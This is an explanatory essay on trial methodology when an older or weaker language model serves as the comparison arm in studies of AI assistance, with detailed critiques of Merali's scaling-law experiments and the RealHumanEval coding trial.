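# Older and weaker language models as the comparison arm in trials of AI assistance

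## What a comparison with an older model measures

A randomized trial of AI assistance estimates how much an AI system changes the work people do. Researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, called "arms", give every arm the same tasks and compare the average results. Most such trials have two arms, one that works with a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and one that works without. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in skill and motivation, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments of this kind and reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments.

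Any such percentage is relative to a comparison group, usually one that works without any AI model (a no-AI arm). This group rarely works without any tools. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running these trials and found that the resources given to control groups varied widely. Some groups had internet search, and others had human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot always compares it with something.

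Some researchers give the comparison group a model too, one that is earlier, smaller or less capable than the model under test. In medicine this is called an active control, because participants in the comparison group get a working tool instead of nothing. One reason to choose this design is that a firm already paying for last year's model wants to know how much an upgrade would help. Another is that developers who refuse to work without AI might still agree to use a slightly worse model. The research organization METR (2026) reported in February that software developers were increasingly declining to join its experiment because they did not want to work without AI. METR thought this probably lowered its estimate of the speedup, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour had also distorted the sample.

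The price of that choice is that the trial answers a different question.

### The total effect and the increment

Take one population and one set of tasks. Let M(none), M(older) and M(newer) stand for the average outcome these people would reach with no AI, with the older model and with the newer one. Then:

total effect = M(newer) − M(none)

increment = M(newer) − M(older)

Adding and subtracting M(older) in the first line connects the two:

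M(newer) − M(none) = [M(older) − M(none)] + [M(newer) − M(older)]

The newer model's total effect, compared with no AI, is the effect of the older model plus the additional effect of the newer one. A trial that compares only the two models estimates just the additional effect, and recruiting more participants won't provide an estimate of the older model's effect.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes 60 minutes without AI, 48 with the older model and 40 with the newer one.

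| | Minutes per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 1.00 |
| Older model | 48 | 1.25 |
| Newer model | 40 | 1.50 |
| Total effect | 20 minutes saved | 0.50 more |
| Increment | 8 minutes saved | 0.25 more |
| Increment as a share of the total effect | 40% | 50% |

The two savings add up to 12 + 8 = 20 minutes. The last row shows that the increment's share depends on the unit, although the people and the models are the same in both columns. The percentage savings don't add up in the same way. The older model cuts the time by 20% and the newer one cuts it by another 17%, but the total saving is 33%, because the 17% applies to 48 minutes and not to 60. Multiplying the fractions of time remaining gives the correct total: 0.80 × 0.833 ≈ 0.67, or 67% of the original time.

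Uplift is the improvement in human performance caused by access to an AI model, and researchers often report it as a ratio to a comparison group. In this example, the newer model's uplift in tasks per hour is 1.5 over no AI and 1.2 over the older model. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the comparison group to interpret either one.

The increment is a lower bound on the total effect only if the older model does no harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 839 Turkish high school students practised mathematics without AI, with ordinary GPT-4, or with GPT-4 instructed to act as a tutor. All of them then sat an exam without help. The students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below the no-AI group (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread), and those with the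 tutor version scored 0.01 below it. Had the researchers left out the no-AI arm, they would have seen the tutor version ahead by 0.18 standard deviations and might well have called it a success, even though the students who used it did no better than those who practised without AI.

### What cancels between two model arms

The main methodological attraction of an older-model arm is that some biases afflict both groups and drop out when researchers subtract one average from the other. Write b for everything that shifts a group's results apart from the model's own usefulness. Then:

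observed difference = increment + [b(newer) − b(older)]

If the two b terms are equal, they cancel. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) states the same condition: the groups should be similar, before and during treatment, in every variable that could influence the outcome except the treatment itself.

A novelty effect, a temporary change in behaviour caused by a tool being new to its user, cancels when both models are equally new. Suppose a new chatbot makes people five minutes faster for the first week. Against a no-AI arm, the invented trial above would show a saving of 60 − 35 = 25 minutes instead of the true 20. With two unfamiliar models, it would show the correct saving of 43 − 35 = 8 minutes. But if participants have used the older model every day for a year and only the newer one is unfamiliar, the result is 48 − 35 = 13 minutes. The same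 five minutes inflate the total effect by 25% but the increment between models by more than 60%. A bias that doesn't cancel distorts the increment by a larger percentage because the increment is smaller than the total effect.

Expectancy effects, changes in effort or outcome caused by what participants believe about their tool, are hard to remove from a no-AI comparison. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that blinding, keeping people unaware of their condition, is often infeasible when the treatment is a conversation with a machine. People who know they have no AI may also react to that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such experiments, lists two opposite reactions among control participants, who may get discouraged and try less or may work harder to prove they can keep up. With two models,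 researchers can at least hide the model's name, though they would still have to test whether participants can guess it. Displaying a well-known version number on the screen would stop expectancy effects from cancelling out between the two groups.

The effect of the interface cancels out if both groups work in the same window with the same functions. *CNS-Obsidian* (2025) used this design to compare the researchers' own specialist model for neurosurgery with OpenAI's GPT-4o among hospital staff. Both models ran in one chat application, which picked one at random for each conversation, and users did not know which they had. The researchers also kept their model at one fixed version throughout the trial, even though parallel experiments suggested that longer training might have improved it.

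Training in tool use is perhaps the easiest condition to get wrong. Even an identical tutorial for both arms will help one group more than the other if it was written around the newer model's behavior. Any skill in writing requests that participants previously acquired with one of the two models will have the same effect.

Enthusiasm may multiply the result, whereas the formula treats it as a bias added to the result. Treating both groups equally does not remove this problem. An eager participant who sends twice as many requests gains more from good answers than from mediocre ones, so the gap between two equally enthusiastic groups can be larger than the gap between two bored ones.

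A comparison with an older model also cancels out some real benefits of having an assistant. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), which tested AI help with forecasting, gave its control group a weaker assistant partly so that those participants would not rush through the questions. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the advice. But if staff take more care when they have any assistant, their employer would count that care as a benefit, and it is part of the assistant's total effect.

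### When two models come out level

A trial that compares only a newer model with an older one cannot show whether either is better than no AI. Suppose both groups average 70 out of 100 on a test. If a group without AI would have scored 50, both models helped a great deal and the newer one added nothing over the older. If that group would also have scored 70, the models may not have helped, participants may hardly have used them, or the test may have been too easy or too hard to show a benefit. If it would have scored 80, both models did harm.

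Drug researchers call the missing property assay sensitivity, which is a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment." The definition comes from ICH E10, a guideline on control groups that an international conference of regulators and drug makers agreed on and FDA then published in the United States. According to the guideline, two treatments can look similar either because both work or because neither does.

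When the newer model clearly beats the older one, the result shows that the trial could detect a difference, which a tie does not show. A win is also evidence that the newer model is better than no AI assistance, provided that the older one is not harmful. That condition did not hold for the Turkish students.

The guideline's remedy is a three-arm trial that compares the new treatment, a known effective treatment and a placebo. If the known treatment beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a benefit, and a tie between the two active treatments becomes informative. In an AI trial, the arms are a newer model, an older model and no AI, and the researchers obtain both brackets of the identity from the same people on the same tasks. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had a reference arm of this sort. Its 101 physicians produced 606 scored responses to clinical cases, 202 in each of three arms,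 and the analysis compared two arms with conventional practice.

The analogy with medicine is imperfect because the standard drug in a three-arm trial has already been shown to work in earlier trials, whereas an older language model often has no such record on the task being studied. If all three groups perform equally well, a reader still cannot tell whether neither model helps or the task cannot detect help. The design works best on tasks where somebody has already measured a benefit from the older model.

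A no-AI arm also brings back METR's recruitment problem. FDA mentions two ways to reduce it. Researchers can make the placebo group smaller than the others, which lowers each volunteer's chance of being assigned to it and makes the comparison between the active treatments more precise. They can also run the placebo group only at the start, for long enough to establish that the trial is sensitive. The second option might help recruit programmers who would agree to work without AI for a week but not for three months.

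If even that is impossible, the guideline allows researchers to rely on evidence from earlier trials, under strict conditions. A team that wants to show that a cheap new model is as good as the established one must set a margin beforehand, which is the largest shortfall it will tolerate. This margin may not exceed the smallest benefit that the established treatment reliably has over placebo. If the established model saves 12 minutes, a margin of 12 minutes would let a useless model pass. The evidence for the 12-minute saving must come from earlier trials with similar participants, tasks and conditions, and it becomes outdated quickly when the models and their users keep changing.

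### How many participants an increment needs

Increments tend to be smaller than total effects, and small effects need large trials. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome among individuals and δ the difference that the researchers hope to detect. With n people in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), the typical size of its chance fluctuation. To detect δ in 80% of trials (80% "power") at the customary 5% significance level, δ has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and 0.84 more to clear it four times out of five. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)², or in round numbers:

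n per arm = 16(σ/δ)²

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation requires 64 people per arm, while detecting a tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,600. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect five times smaller requires 25 times as many participants. If σ is 20 minutes in the invented example, detecting the total effect of 20 minutes requires 16 people per arm, and detecting the increment of 8 minutes requires 100.

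Few teams recruit enough participants to detect small increments. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Split evenly between two arms, 110 people give 80% power to detect effects of about 0.54σ. For a true increment of 0.1σ, the power is about 8%, so by far the most likely result is an uninformative one, with no significant difference between the arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims, which raises the 16 in the formula to roughly 27 and the 1,600 participants per arm to about 2,700.

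The FDA makes the same point about drugs and adds that the expected difference between two active drugs is "always" smaller than the difference between the new drug and placebo. That is a fair planning assumption if the comparison drug works.

Trials need far fewer participants if each person works under both conditions, because stable differences between people then don't affect the comparison. If a person's results under the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.1σ takes about 800 people in total instead of 3,200. The drawback is that habits people form with the first model carry over to the second.

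### Four kinds of weaker model

So far, "older" has meant any weaker model. Researchers have weakened the comparison in at least four ways, and the increment measures something different in each.

In the most literal version of this design, the comparison group gets an earlier release. Between releases, a developer may change the model's size, training data and training methods, as well as the product around it, so the difference between the groups reflects the combined effect of all the changes. That combined effect is what a buyer deciding on an upgrade needs to know, but it does little to explain why the newer model helps more.

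A smaller model from the same family gives a cleaner comparison. If the developer trained both models in the same way, the difference between them reflects scale. Researchers often express scale as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A third possibility is that the comparison model has had less instruction training. A "base" model has only learned to continue a piece of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on requests and suitable answers, so comparing the two versions estimates how much that training helps users. The cancellation argument is weaker for this comparison, because people have to phrase their requests differently for a base model, and practice with ordinary chatbots prepares them only for the assistant arm.

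Finally, researchers can keep the same model and restrict its prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it and that users do not see. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same app for all three arms. Two arms had detailed prompts for preparing a patient for a doctor's appointment, while the control prompt told the model to answer health questions, stay on health topics and give no medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. The difference between the arms is therefore the effect of the prompts. Because every arm used AI, the trial does not show whether talking to a chatbot before an appointment is better than not doing so. The researchers meant the control to approximate an average user's experience, but this is debatable because people who consult a chatbot at home do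 not usually tell it not to give advice.

A comparison group can fall into more than one of these categories. The weaker assistant in *AI-Augmented Predictions* was a much smaller model and was also instructed not to make forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two assistants came from the model and how much from the instructions.

### What the 2026 guidelines ask of the comparison

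*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires researchers to specify and justify their control condition. Guideline 25 lists four options: no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. It doesn't name older models, so one would have to count as an alternative tool or, where people already use it at work, as standard practice. The conditions should otherwise be identical. Under Guideline 14, this includes the interface's layout and the participants' access to information, and if the control group has no AI, its interface should have the AI functions switched off. Under Guideline 19, the study's title should state the comparison condition.

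The guidelines are not quite consistent about whether a trial between two models falls within their scope. Their glossary describes an AI evaluation trial as one that assigns people to conditions "with and without AI access", yet its entry on comparators accepts a different AI system as the comparison. The guidelines also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Their demand for a justification still seems right, and it matches what practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, who report proposals to name the technology that the AI replaces and to base the choice of control on the decision that the result will inform.

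The guidelines' template for stating results includes the comparison. For the invented trial, the statement would be "Among these workers, assignment to the newer model saved an estimated 8 minutes per task compared with the older model over the period of the study." It would be false to say "AI saved 8 minutes per task", because the same workers saved 20 minutes compared with having no AI.

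## Professionals assigned to one of thirteen models

A trial with a single older-model arm measures only one increment, and its size depends on which older model the researchers picked. Two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, avoid relying on one older model. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested translators, and Merali (2025), in a second paper with the same main title, tested consultants, data analysts and managers. In both, he gave each participant either one of thirteen language models of varying strength or no AI, then fitted a line through the results. The slope of that line is the increment per unit of model progress. If working time falls by 50 seconds with every tenfold increase in training compute, a model with a hundred times the compute of another saves 100 seconds more.

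Spreading participants across thirteen models leaves few users for each. The second experiment had about 24 completed tasks per model, far too few to compare any two models directly, so nearly all the statistical power comes from assuming that results follow a straight line when plotted against compute. Merali randomized which model people got but could not randomize compute itself. Existing models also differ in developer, age and training method, so the slope of the line also reflects whatever else tends to change with compute. With only thirteen models, one or two unusual ones can change the slope.

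### Translators

The 300 translators came from the freelancing sites Freelancer and Fiverr, with equal numbers translating from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. They first translated a baseline text without AI or any other software. Merali used this text to measure skill and discarded the later results of anyone who translated it badly. Participants then translated five more short texts, each taking about ten minutes, with or without a model. They practised with their model before each text. They earned $10 in total, plus $2 for every text that three professional graders gave an average score of at least 6 out of 7. The graders could earn up to double their pay by scoring close to one another's average, which rewards agreement and only indirectly accuracy.

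People without AI took 601 seconds per text on average, and people with any of the models took 414, or 31% less. Grades were 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it. The gap in grades could be due to chance, because a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if AI made no difference (p = 0.148).

Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time they took by 12.3%. It also raised their grades by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

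By a rough estimate from these numbers, a trial with only an older model as its comparison arm would have missed more than half of the benefit of AI assistance. The thirteen models covered a little over two orders of magnitude in compute. If the average user's model sat in the middle of a hundredfold range and the line was straight, the weakest model would cut the time per text from 601 seconds to about 465, and the strongest would cut it to about 363. The strongest model would then save 238 seconds compared with no AI, but only 102 seconds, or 43% of that saving, compared with the weakest model.

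The 12.3% figure comes from a regression of time in seconds, in which each tenfold increase in compute saved 50.9 seconds, or 12.3% of the 414 seconds that AI users averaged. The paper's appendix also reports a regression of the logarithm of time. Its slope of −0.0933 corresponds to a smaller saving of about 9% per tenfold increase (1 − e^(−0.0933) ≈ 0.089).

The regression in seconds gives slow tasks much more weight than quick ones, while the regression in logarithms compares proportions, so a fall from 10 minutes to 9 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 90. This matters because the times were very uneven. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 510 seconds around an average of 414, and since times can't be negative, some translations must have been very slow. The regression in seconds is more relevant to an agency that pays by the hour, while the logarithmic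 estimate of 9% better describes the typical text. The two estimates differ more over larger jumps. For the 70-fold increase that Merali calls a "GPT-jump", the paper gives 22.7%, while the logarithmic slope implies about 16%.

The slope's precision is also unclear. The standard errors match the formula for 1,500 independent translations, although only 300 people produced them. They are roughly right if each person was assigned a new model for every text, but much too small if each person kept one model throughout. The paper reads as though people kept their model, but Merali's registration of the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), describes a division into fourteen groups "in each follow-up task". The counts fit the registration, because there were 108 translations without AI, and the total would be a multiple of five if each person in that group had translated all five texts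 without it.

### Did better models mostly help slower translators?

Merali split the translators at the median time on the baseline text. For each tenfold increase in compute, the faster half saved 4.9% of their time and the slower half saved 21.1% (p = 0.017 for the difference). Merali concludes that the least skilled gain the most from scaling, more than four times as much as the more skilled.

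This is right in seconds, with slopes of about 21 seconds for the fast group and 90 for the slow group. But the published percentages can be reproduced only by dividing both slopes by 427 seconds, the average over all 1,500 translations. Neither group was near that average. According to the same regression, AI users in the slow group took about ten minutes per text and those in the fast group a little under four. Relative to their own times, slow translators saved about 15% per tenfold increase and fast ones about 9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

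Slower workers have more minutes to save, which may reasonably matter to a manager deciding who should get the better model. The claim about inequality is weaker, because if everybody gets faster by a similar proportion, their relative earnings per hour of text work stay roughly the same.

### Consultants, data analysts and managers

For the second experiment, Merali recruited over 500 people, most of them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience in their profession, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening survey. The work was more varied than translation. Data analysts wrote a memo about a website test, managers chose a steel supplier for a construction bid, and consultants planned a skincare brand's response to a viral complaint. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average.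 The pay was $15, plus another $15 for a grade of 5 or more out of 7.

Participants with AI all used the same custom-built website and practised on it first, which removes much of the interface problem. The website offered only text chat, with no code execution or other tools. According to a January 2026 post that reuses the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, the models ranged from Llama-2, released by Meta in July 2023, to GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025.

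The no-AI group was large this time, about a third of the sample. The paper's headline result is that base earnings per minute were 81.3% higher with AI, at $1.24 compared with $0.69. That percentage is probably too high, because the $0.69 is the constant in a regression that controls for profession and task. Such a constant normally describes one reference profession and task, not the whole group. The no-AI group's plain average was $0.98, and AI users earned $0.49 more, or 50%.

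Average time fell much less, by 101 seconds out of 1,600 (6%), and the margin of error easily includes no saving. Both results are possible because base pay was fixed per task. Somebody who finishes in three minutes earns $5 a minute, and a modest number of such people can raise average earnings per minute while barely changing the average time.

Merali also found that each additional year in a model's release date was associated with 8% less time on a task (p ≈ 0.04), or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. The reduction was 10.7% on "non-agentic" tasks, which consist of analysis and writing. It was 4.8% on "agentic" tasks, which need several steps with outside tools such as spreadsheets, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

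The relationship between training compute and time taken is much less certain. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% interval runs from 16% less to 6% more (p ≈ 0.31). The trial would have needed around 2,400 people with AI to detect a slope that small with 80% power, but the compute regression had 316 observations.

### The no-AI group at month zero

The yearly slope looks much firmer than the compute slope partly because the two regressions include different people. The yearly regression measures time as the number of months from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the release of the participant's model. People without AI had no model to date, but Merali assigned them zero months and kept them in. The yearly regression therefore has 473 observations, while the compute regression has only the 316 from AI users.

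So the regression treats people with no AI as if they had used a model from November 2022. If every model cut a 25-minute task to 20 minutes, the line would be flat among AI users. But if a third of the sample had no AI and was placed at month zero with an average of 25 minutes, the line would slope downwards, wrongly suggesting that models improved every year. The published slope therefore combines the added effect of newer models with the total effect of having AI.

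The size of the distortion depends on the release dates. If the thirteen models were spaced evenly between July 2023 and August 2025, with equal numbers of users, the average model came out 20.5 months after ChatGPT, and ordinary regression arithmetic gives approximately:

published slope = 0.70 × (effect of any AI ÷ 20.5 months) + 0.30 × (slope among AI users)

The first term gets most of the weight because the distance from zero to a typical release date is greater than most of the distances between models. Setting the slope among AI users to zero isolates the first term. This assumes that GPT-5 helped people no more than Llama-2 did. The table compares the resulting slopes with the published ones.

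| Outcome | Effect of any AI against none | Monthly slope if all models helped equally | Published monthly slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earnings per minute | $0.56 | $0.019 | $0.019 |
| Total earnings per minute, with bonuses | $1.06 | $0.036 | $0.037 |
| Grade on non-agentic tasks | 0.82 points | 0.028 points | 0.032 points |

The earnings slopes would have been practically the same if the model's age had made no difference. Their p-values, though below 0.01, are therefore not strong evidence that newer models are worth more than older ones. This comparison is approximate, because the earnings effects come from a slightly smaller sample than the slopes, and other plausible spacings of the release dates move the predicted slopes by about a tenth.

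The same check is rougher for time, because the paper does not report the effect of any AI in logarithms. AI users' typical time would have to be about 19% below that of people without AI to produce the whole 8% a year. The paper's average times and average earnings per minute together suggest a large enough gap, about 21%, if times follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed curve for task times, with a long tail of slow ones.

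Newer models may still have helped more than older ones. The slope among AI users gets so little weight, and comes from so few people per model, that the data would also fit a true yearly improvement as large as the published one. The experiment gives decent evidence that AI raised earnings and grades, but very little about how much more GPT-5 helped than Llama-2.

The contrast between agentic and non-agentic tasks has the same weakness. Having any AI raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on non-agentic tasks and by $0.18 on agentic ones, and the yearly slopes include that difference because the no-AI group is placed at month zero. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in compute went with 5.4% less time on non-agentic tasks and 6.5% less on agentic ones. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but they give no sign that agentic work benefits less from better models.

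Merali could easily fix this by rerunning the yearly regression on only the 316 AI users, or by keeping everyone and adding a separate indicator for having no AI, so that the jump from no AI to some AI no longer distorts the estimated slope. He does not appear to have published such a correction. The paper's submission history lists one version, from 24 December 2025, and the January post repeats the 8%. He is also building ECONbench, a standing panel of professionals who will do standardized tasks whenever a major model comes out. The panel could compare new models with old ones directly if some members keep using the old ones.

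The registration is another reason to put less weight on the yearly slope. The paper cites the registration number of the translation trial. A separate entry that Merali filed in May 2025 fits the second experiment better, although it planned for 250 people, sixteen models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. Its main analysis is productivity against the logarithm of compute. The public part of the entry includes neither release dates nor a no-AI group, but the detailed analysis plan is private. If this is the right registration, the main registered result on time is the compute slope (p = 0.31).

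### Compute or algorithms

The abstract of the second paper attributes 56% of the yearly gain to increased compute and 44% to algorithmic progress, meaning better architectures, data and training methods. The calculation is a subtraction:

1. The yearly slope is 0.0069 per month in log time, or 0.083 per year.
2. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which is 0.785 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Multiplied by the compute slope of 0.0608, this gives 0.048 per year.
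3. The remainder, 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035, goes to algorithms.

These figures give 58% and 42%, the split used in the paper's discussion section. The 56/44 split appears to come from the yearly regression without background controls, whose slope is 0.0071 a month. This discrepancy is harmless, but step 1 includes people without AI and step 2 excludes them, which is a problem.

The remainder therefore includes some of the benefit of having a chatbot at all, which is neither compute growth nor algorithmic progress between models. Compute would account for 96% of the yearly slope among AI users if that slope were 0.050, and 160% if it were 0.030. In the second case, better algorithms would appear to have made people slower. The slope could also be higher than 0.083, which would make compute's share lower than published.

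A second bias inflates the estimated effect of compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. Including both compute and model age in one regression would address this. The paper announces such a regression, but its tables don't contain one. It would probably not have helped much, because the newer of the thirteen models also had more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate precisely.

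Sampling error alone is enough to make the split unreliable. If we take the 0.083 as exact, the 95% interval for the contribution of compute runs from −52% to 167% of the total. Merali acknowledges "some uncertainty in the exact split", but this understates how wide the interval is.

The paper's forecast for the whole economy is affected by these problems. Using a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu, it multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175%) and by labour's share of costs (57%) to get about 20% higher US productivity within a decade. The 175% starts from the 81.3% premium for having AI and adds five years of 8% improvements. But the 8% already contains some of that premium, so the forecast counts part of it twice. With the plain 50% premium and no yearly improvement, the formula gives 5.7%. This isn't a better forecast,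 since models have kept improving, but it shows that most of the 20% comes from the premium and the yearly improvement, which the experiment did not measure well.

### Better models, same grades

Merali also had eleven models do the non-agentic tasks alone, with one attempt at the same prompt, and gave their answers to the same kind of expert grader. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale with every tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged above 6, while people working without AI averaged 3.52.

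People working with AI scored about 4.35 on average, apparently regardless of which model they had. The slope was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute (p ≈ 0.85). Users of weak models improved on the models' own answers, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but users of the strongest models submitted work that was, on average, worse than the models' own answers, which scored between 5 and 6.

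Merali proposes that people can only improve a draft that is slightly better than their own work, and that they bring a much better one back down towards their own level. This is plausible, since a consultant who cannot tell a draft that scores 6 from one that scores 4 may well cut the paragraph that earned the higher score. But the averages also fit many other explanations in which the user's contribution limits the result, and according to the January post, the mechanism is unknown and the experiment was not designed to find it.

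The flat line may be noise. It rests on only 167 observations, about 13 per model, and the 95% interval for its slope runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold increase. In translation, assisted grades rose by 0.25 points, just inside that interval, so the two experiments may not disagree about quality. The interval does exclude 0.51, the slope for models alone, so the small sample can't explain the whole gap between models alone and models with users. The second experiment therefore supports the claim that assisted grades rise more slowly than the models' own grades, but not the stronger claim that they don't rise.

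In the yearly regression for the same grades, quality on non-agentic tasks rises by 0.38 points a year, with a very small p-value. This is not clear evidence that newer models improve assisted work, because the regression includes the no-AI group at month zero. As the table above shows, nearly all of the rise would appear even if quality were flat among AI users.

The bonus is another possible explanation. A grade of 5 doubled the pay and a grade of 7 earned nothing more, so participants had no financial reason to polish an answer that already seemed good enough. The paper's introduction describes users as settling for a fixed standard of quality. But if such people could judge their own work, I would expect their grades to cluster at or above 5, and the average was 4.35. Translators also had a threshold, at 6 out of 7, and their grades did rise with compute. The biggest problem with this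 explanation is that a lazy participant with a strong model could easily earn the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. The threshold can explain why people didn't improve an answer worth a 6, but it doesn't easily explain why they edited it down to a 4.

The chat-only interface probably matters less for this comparison than for others. It certainly hindered people on the agentic tasks, where they had to move results by hand between the chat window and a spreadsheet. But the non-agentic tasks were self-contained text, and anyone could have pasted in the full brief. The interface could still flatten the line if people asked short questions about parts of the task without giving the model the material it needed for a complete answer.

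Some participants may not have used their model much. They rated their own use at 3.59 out of 5 on average. Somebody who writes most of a memo unaided will get much the same grade with Llama-2 as with GPT-5, and a group with enough of these people will show a shallow slope even if everybody else benefits fully. An employer would then need to give people who never ask for a draft a reason to ask, whereas on Merali's account people spoil good drafts and need to learn when to leave them alone.

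The data to decide between these explanations may already exist, because the website recorded how participants used their models. Comparing each submission with the text the model produced in that session would show whether participants received excellent drafts and made them worse, or never received any.

A medical trial offers some evidence for the second possibility. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they normally would. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.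 In the conversations, some users left out important details or passed over the models' correct suggestions.

The medical trial is only partly comparable to the consulting tasks. Merali's participants could paste in a whole written brief, and those with AI did clearly better than those without it. The medical participants had to describe a situation in their own words, as a patient would, and AI did not help them reach better answers. The three models in the medical trial also dated from roughly the same period, so the trial provides little evidence about what a newer model adds over an older one. As in the Turkish mathematics trial, the lack of benefit was visible only in comparison with the control group.

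## Programmers given smaller and larger code models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used only three strengths of code model, compared with Merali's thirteen models. Just under 60 programmers used each strength, and another 39 had no AI. The models are several generations old, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. The design is still unusual because it measures both the total effect of AI assistance and the added effect of a stronger model, for the same kind of people on the same tasks.

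Two of the models, CodeLlama-7b and CodeLlama-34b, belong to Meta's CodeLlama family of programming models. They have 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The third was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers picked these three because their scores clearly differed on HumanEval, a fixed set of problems for which a model writes short programs that automatic tests then check. The two CodeLlama models differ mostly in size, while GPT-3.5 also differs from them in developer, data and training methods.

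Two groups used each model, one through autocomplete and the other through chat. In the autocomplete groups, the model suggested code in grey whenever the programmer stopped typing for two seconds, and the programmer could press tab to accept it. In the chat groups, the model answered questions in a side window and had no access to the task or the code in the editor. Autocomplete used the base versions of the models and chat used the instruction-trained versions, so any difference between the autocomplete and chat groups could come from the interface, the model version, or both.

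The participants came from university mailing lists and social media. About 79% studied computer science, and 67% already used AI for coding at least once a week. Each person worked in only one condition. Everyone used the same web-based editor and had 35 minutes to solve as many of 17 Python problems as possible. The problems were of three kinds: short algorithmic puzzles, mostly from HumanEval; changes to existing code; and data tasks, some of which showed a table before and after a transformation and required the programmer to work out the steps. None of the models could solve all 17 problems alone.

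The rules also banned Google and every other outside resource. Programmers in the no-AI arm therefore had less help than usual, which probably inflates the measured effect of having a model over having none. The ban should distort comparisons between smaller and larger models less, because everyone in those comparisons had a model to ask.

After randomization, the researchers dropped 16 of the 229 participants because they had completed no task or had written no code for 15 minutes. This could bias comparisons between the groups. If more people finish nothing with a weak model, or with no model, dropping them makes that group look better than it was.

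### Time per task and tasks completed

The researchers planned for 50 participants per condition but got about 30, so they combined the autocomplete and chat groups for each model. The no-AI group averaged 400 seconds per task.

| | Difference from no AI | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 400 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 410 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 336 seconds |
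| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 322 seconds |
| GPT-4o (not randomized) | −60 seconds | 340 seconds |

Only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant (p = 0.04). For CodeLlama-34b the p-value was 0.12.

GPT-3.5's measured benefit depends heavily on the comparison arm. Its total effect, compared with no AI, is a saving of 78 seconds. Compared with CodeLlama-34b, the saving is 14 seconds, or 18% of the total effect. Compared with CodeLlama-7b, it is 88 seconds, because CodeLlama-7b's users were 10 seconds slower than people with no AI. Those 10 seconds could easily be chance, so they don't show that the small model did harm. But without a no-AI arm, researchers would have reported the 88 seconds with no way to tell that it was more than GPT-3.5's total effect.

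The trial was too small to measure the differences between models well. Its p-values imply a standard deviation between programmers of roughly 150 to 200 seconds, depending on whether they already include the correction for multiple comparisons. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the 14-second difference between GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b would require roughly 1,800 to 3,300 programmers per group. Even the 74-second difference between the two CodeLlamas would require 66 to 117 per group, slightly more than the trial had.

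Mozannar and colleagues added a GPT-4o group when OpenAI released that model, which brought the total from 213 participants to 243. GPT-4o is much stronger than GPT-3.5 but appeared to save programmers no more time. However, the study did not randomize participants between GPT-4o and the other conditions, so a change in who signed up could explain the result.

No model led to a statistically significant change in the number of tasks completed, which averaged 3.6 per person across the original seven conditions. Among the three randomized models, GPT-3.5 users completed the most tasks and CodeLlama-7b users the fewest. The researchers suspect that the session was too short. This is consistent with the timings, since saving 78 seconds on each of 3.6 tasks frees less than five minutes, and an average completed task took more than five and a half.

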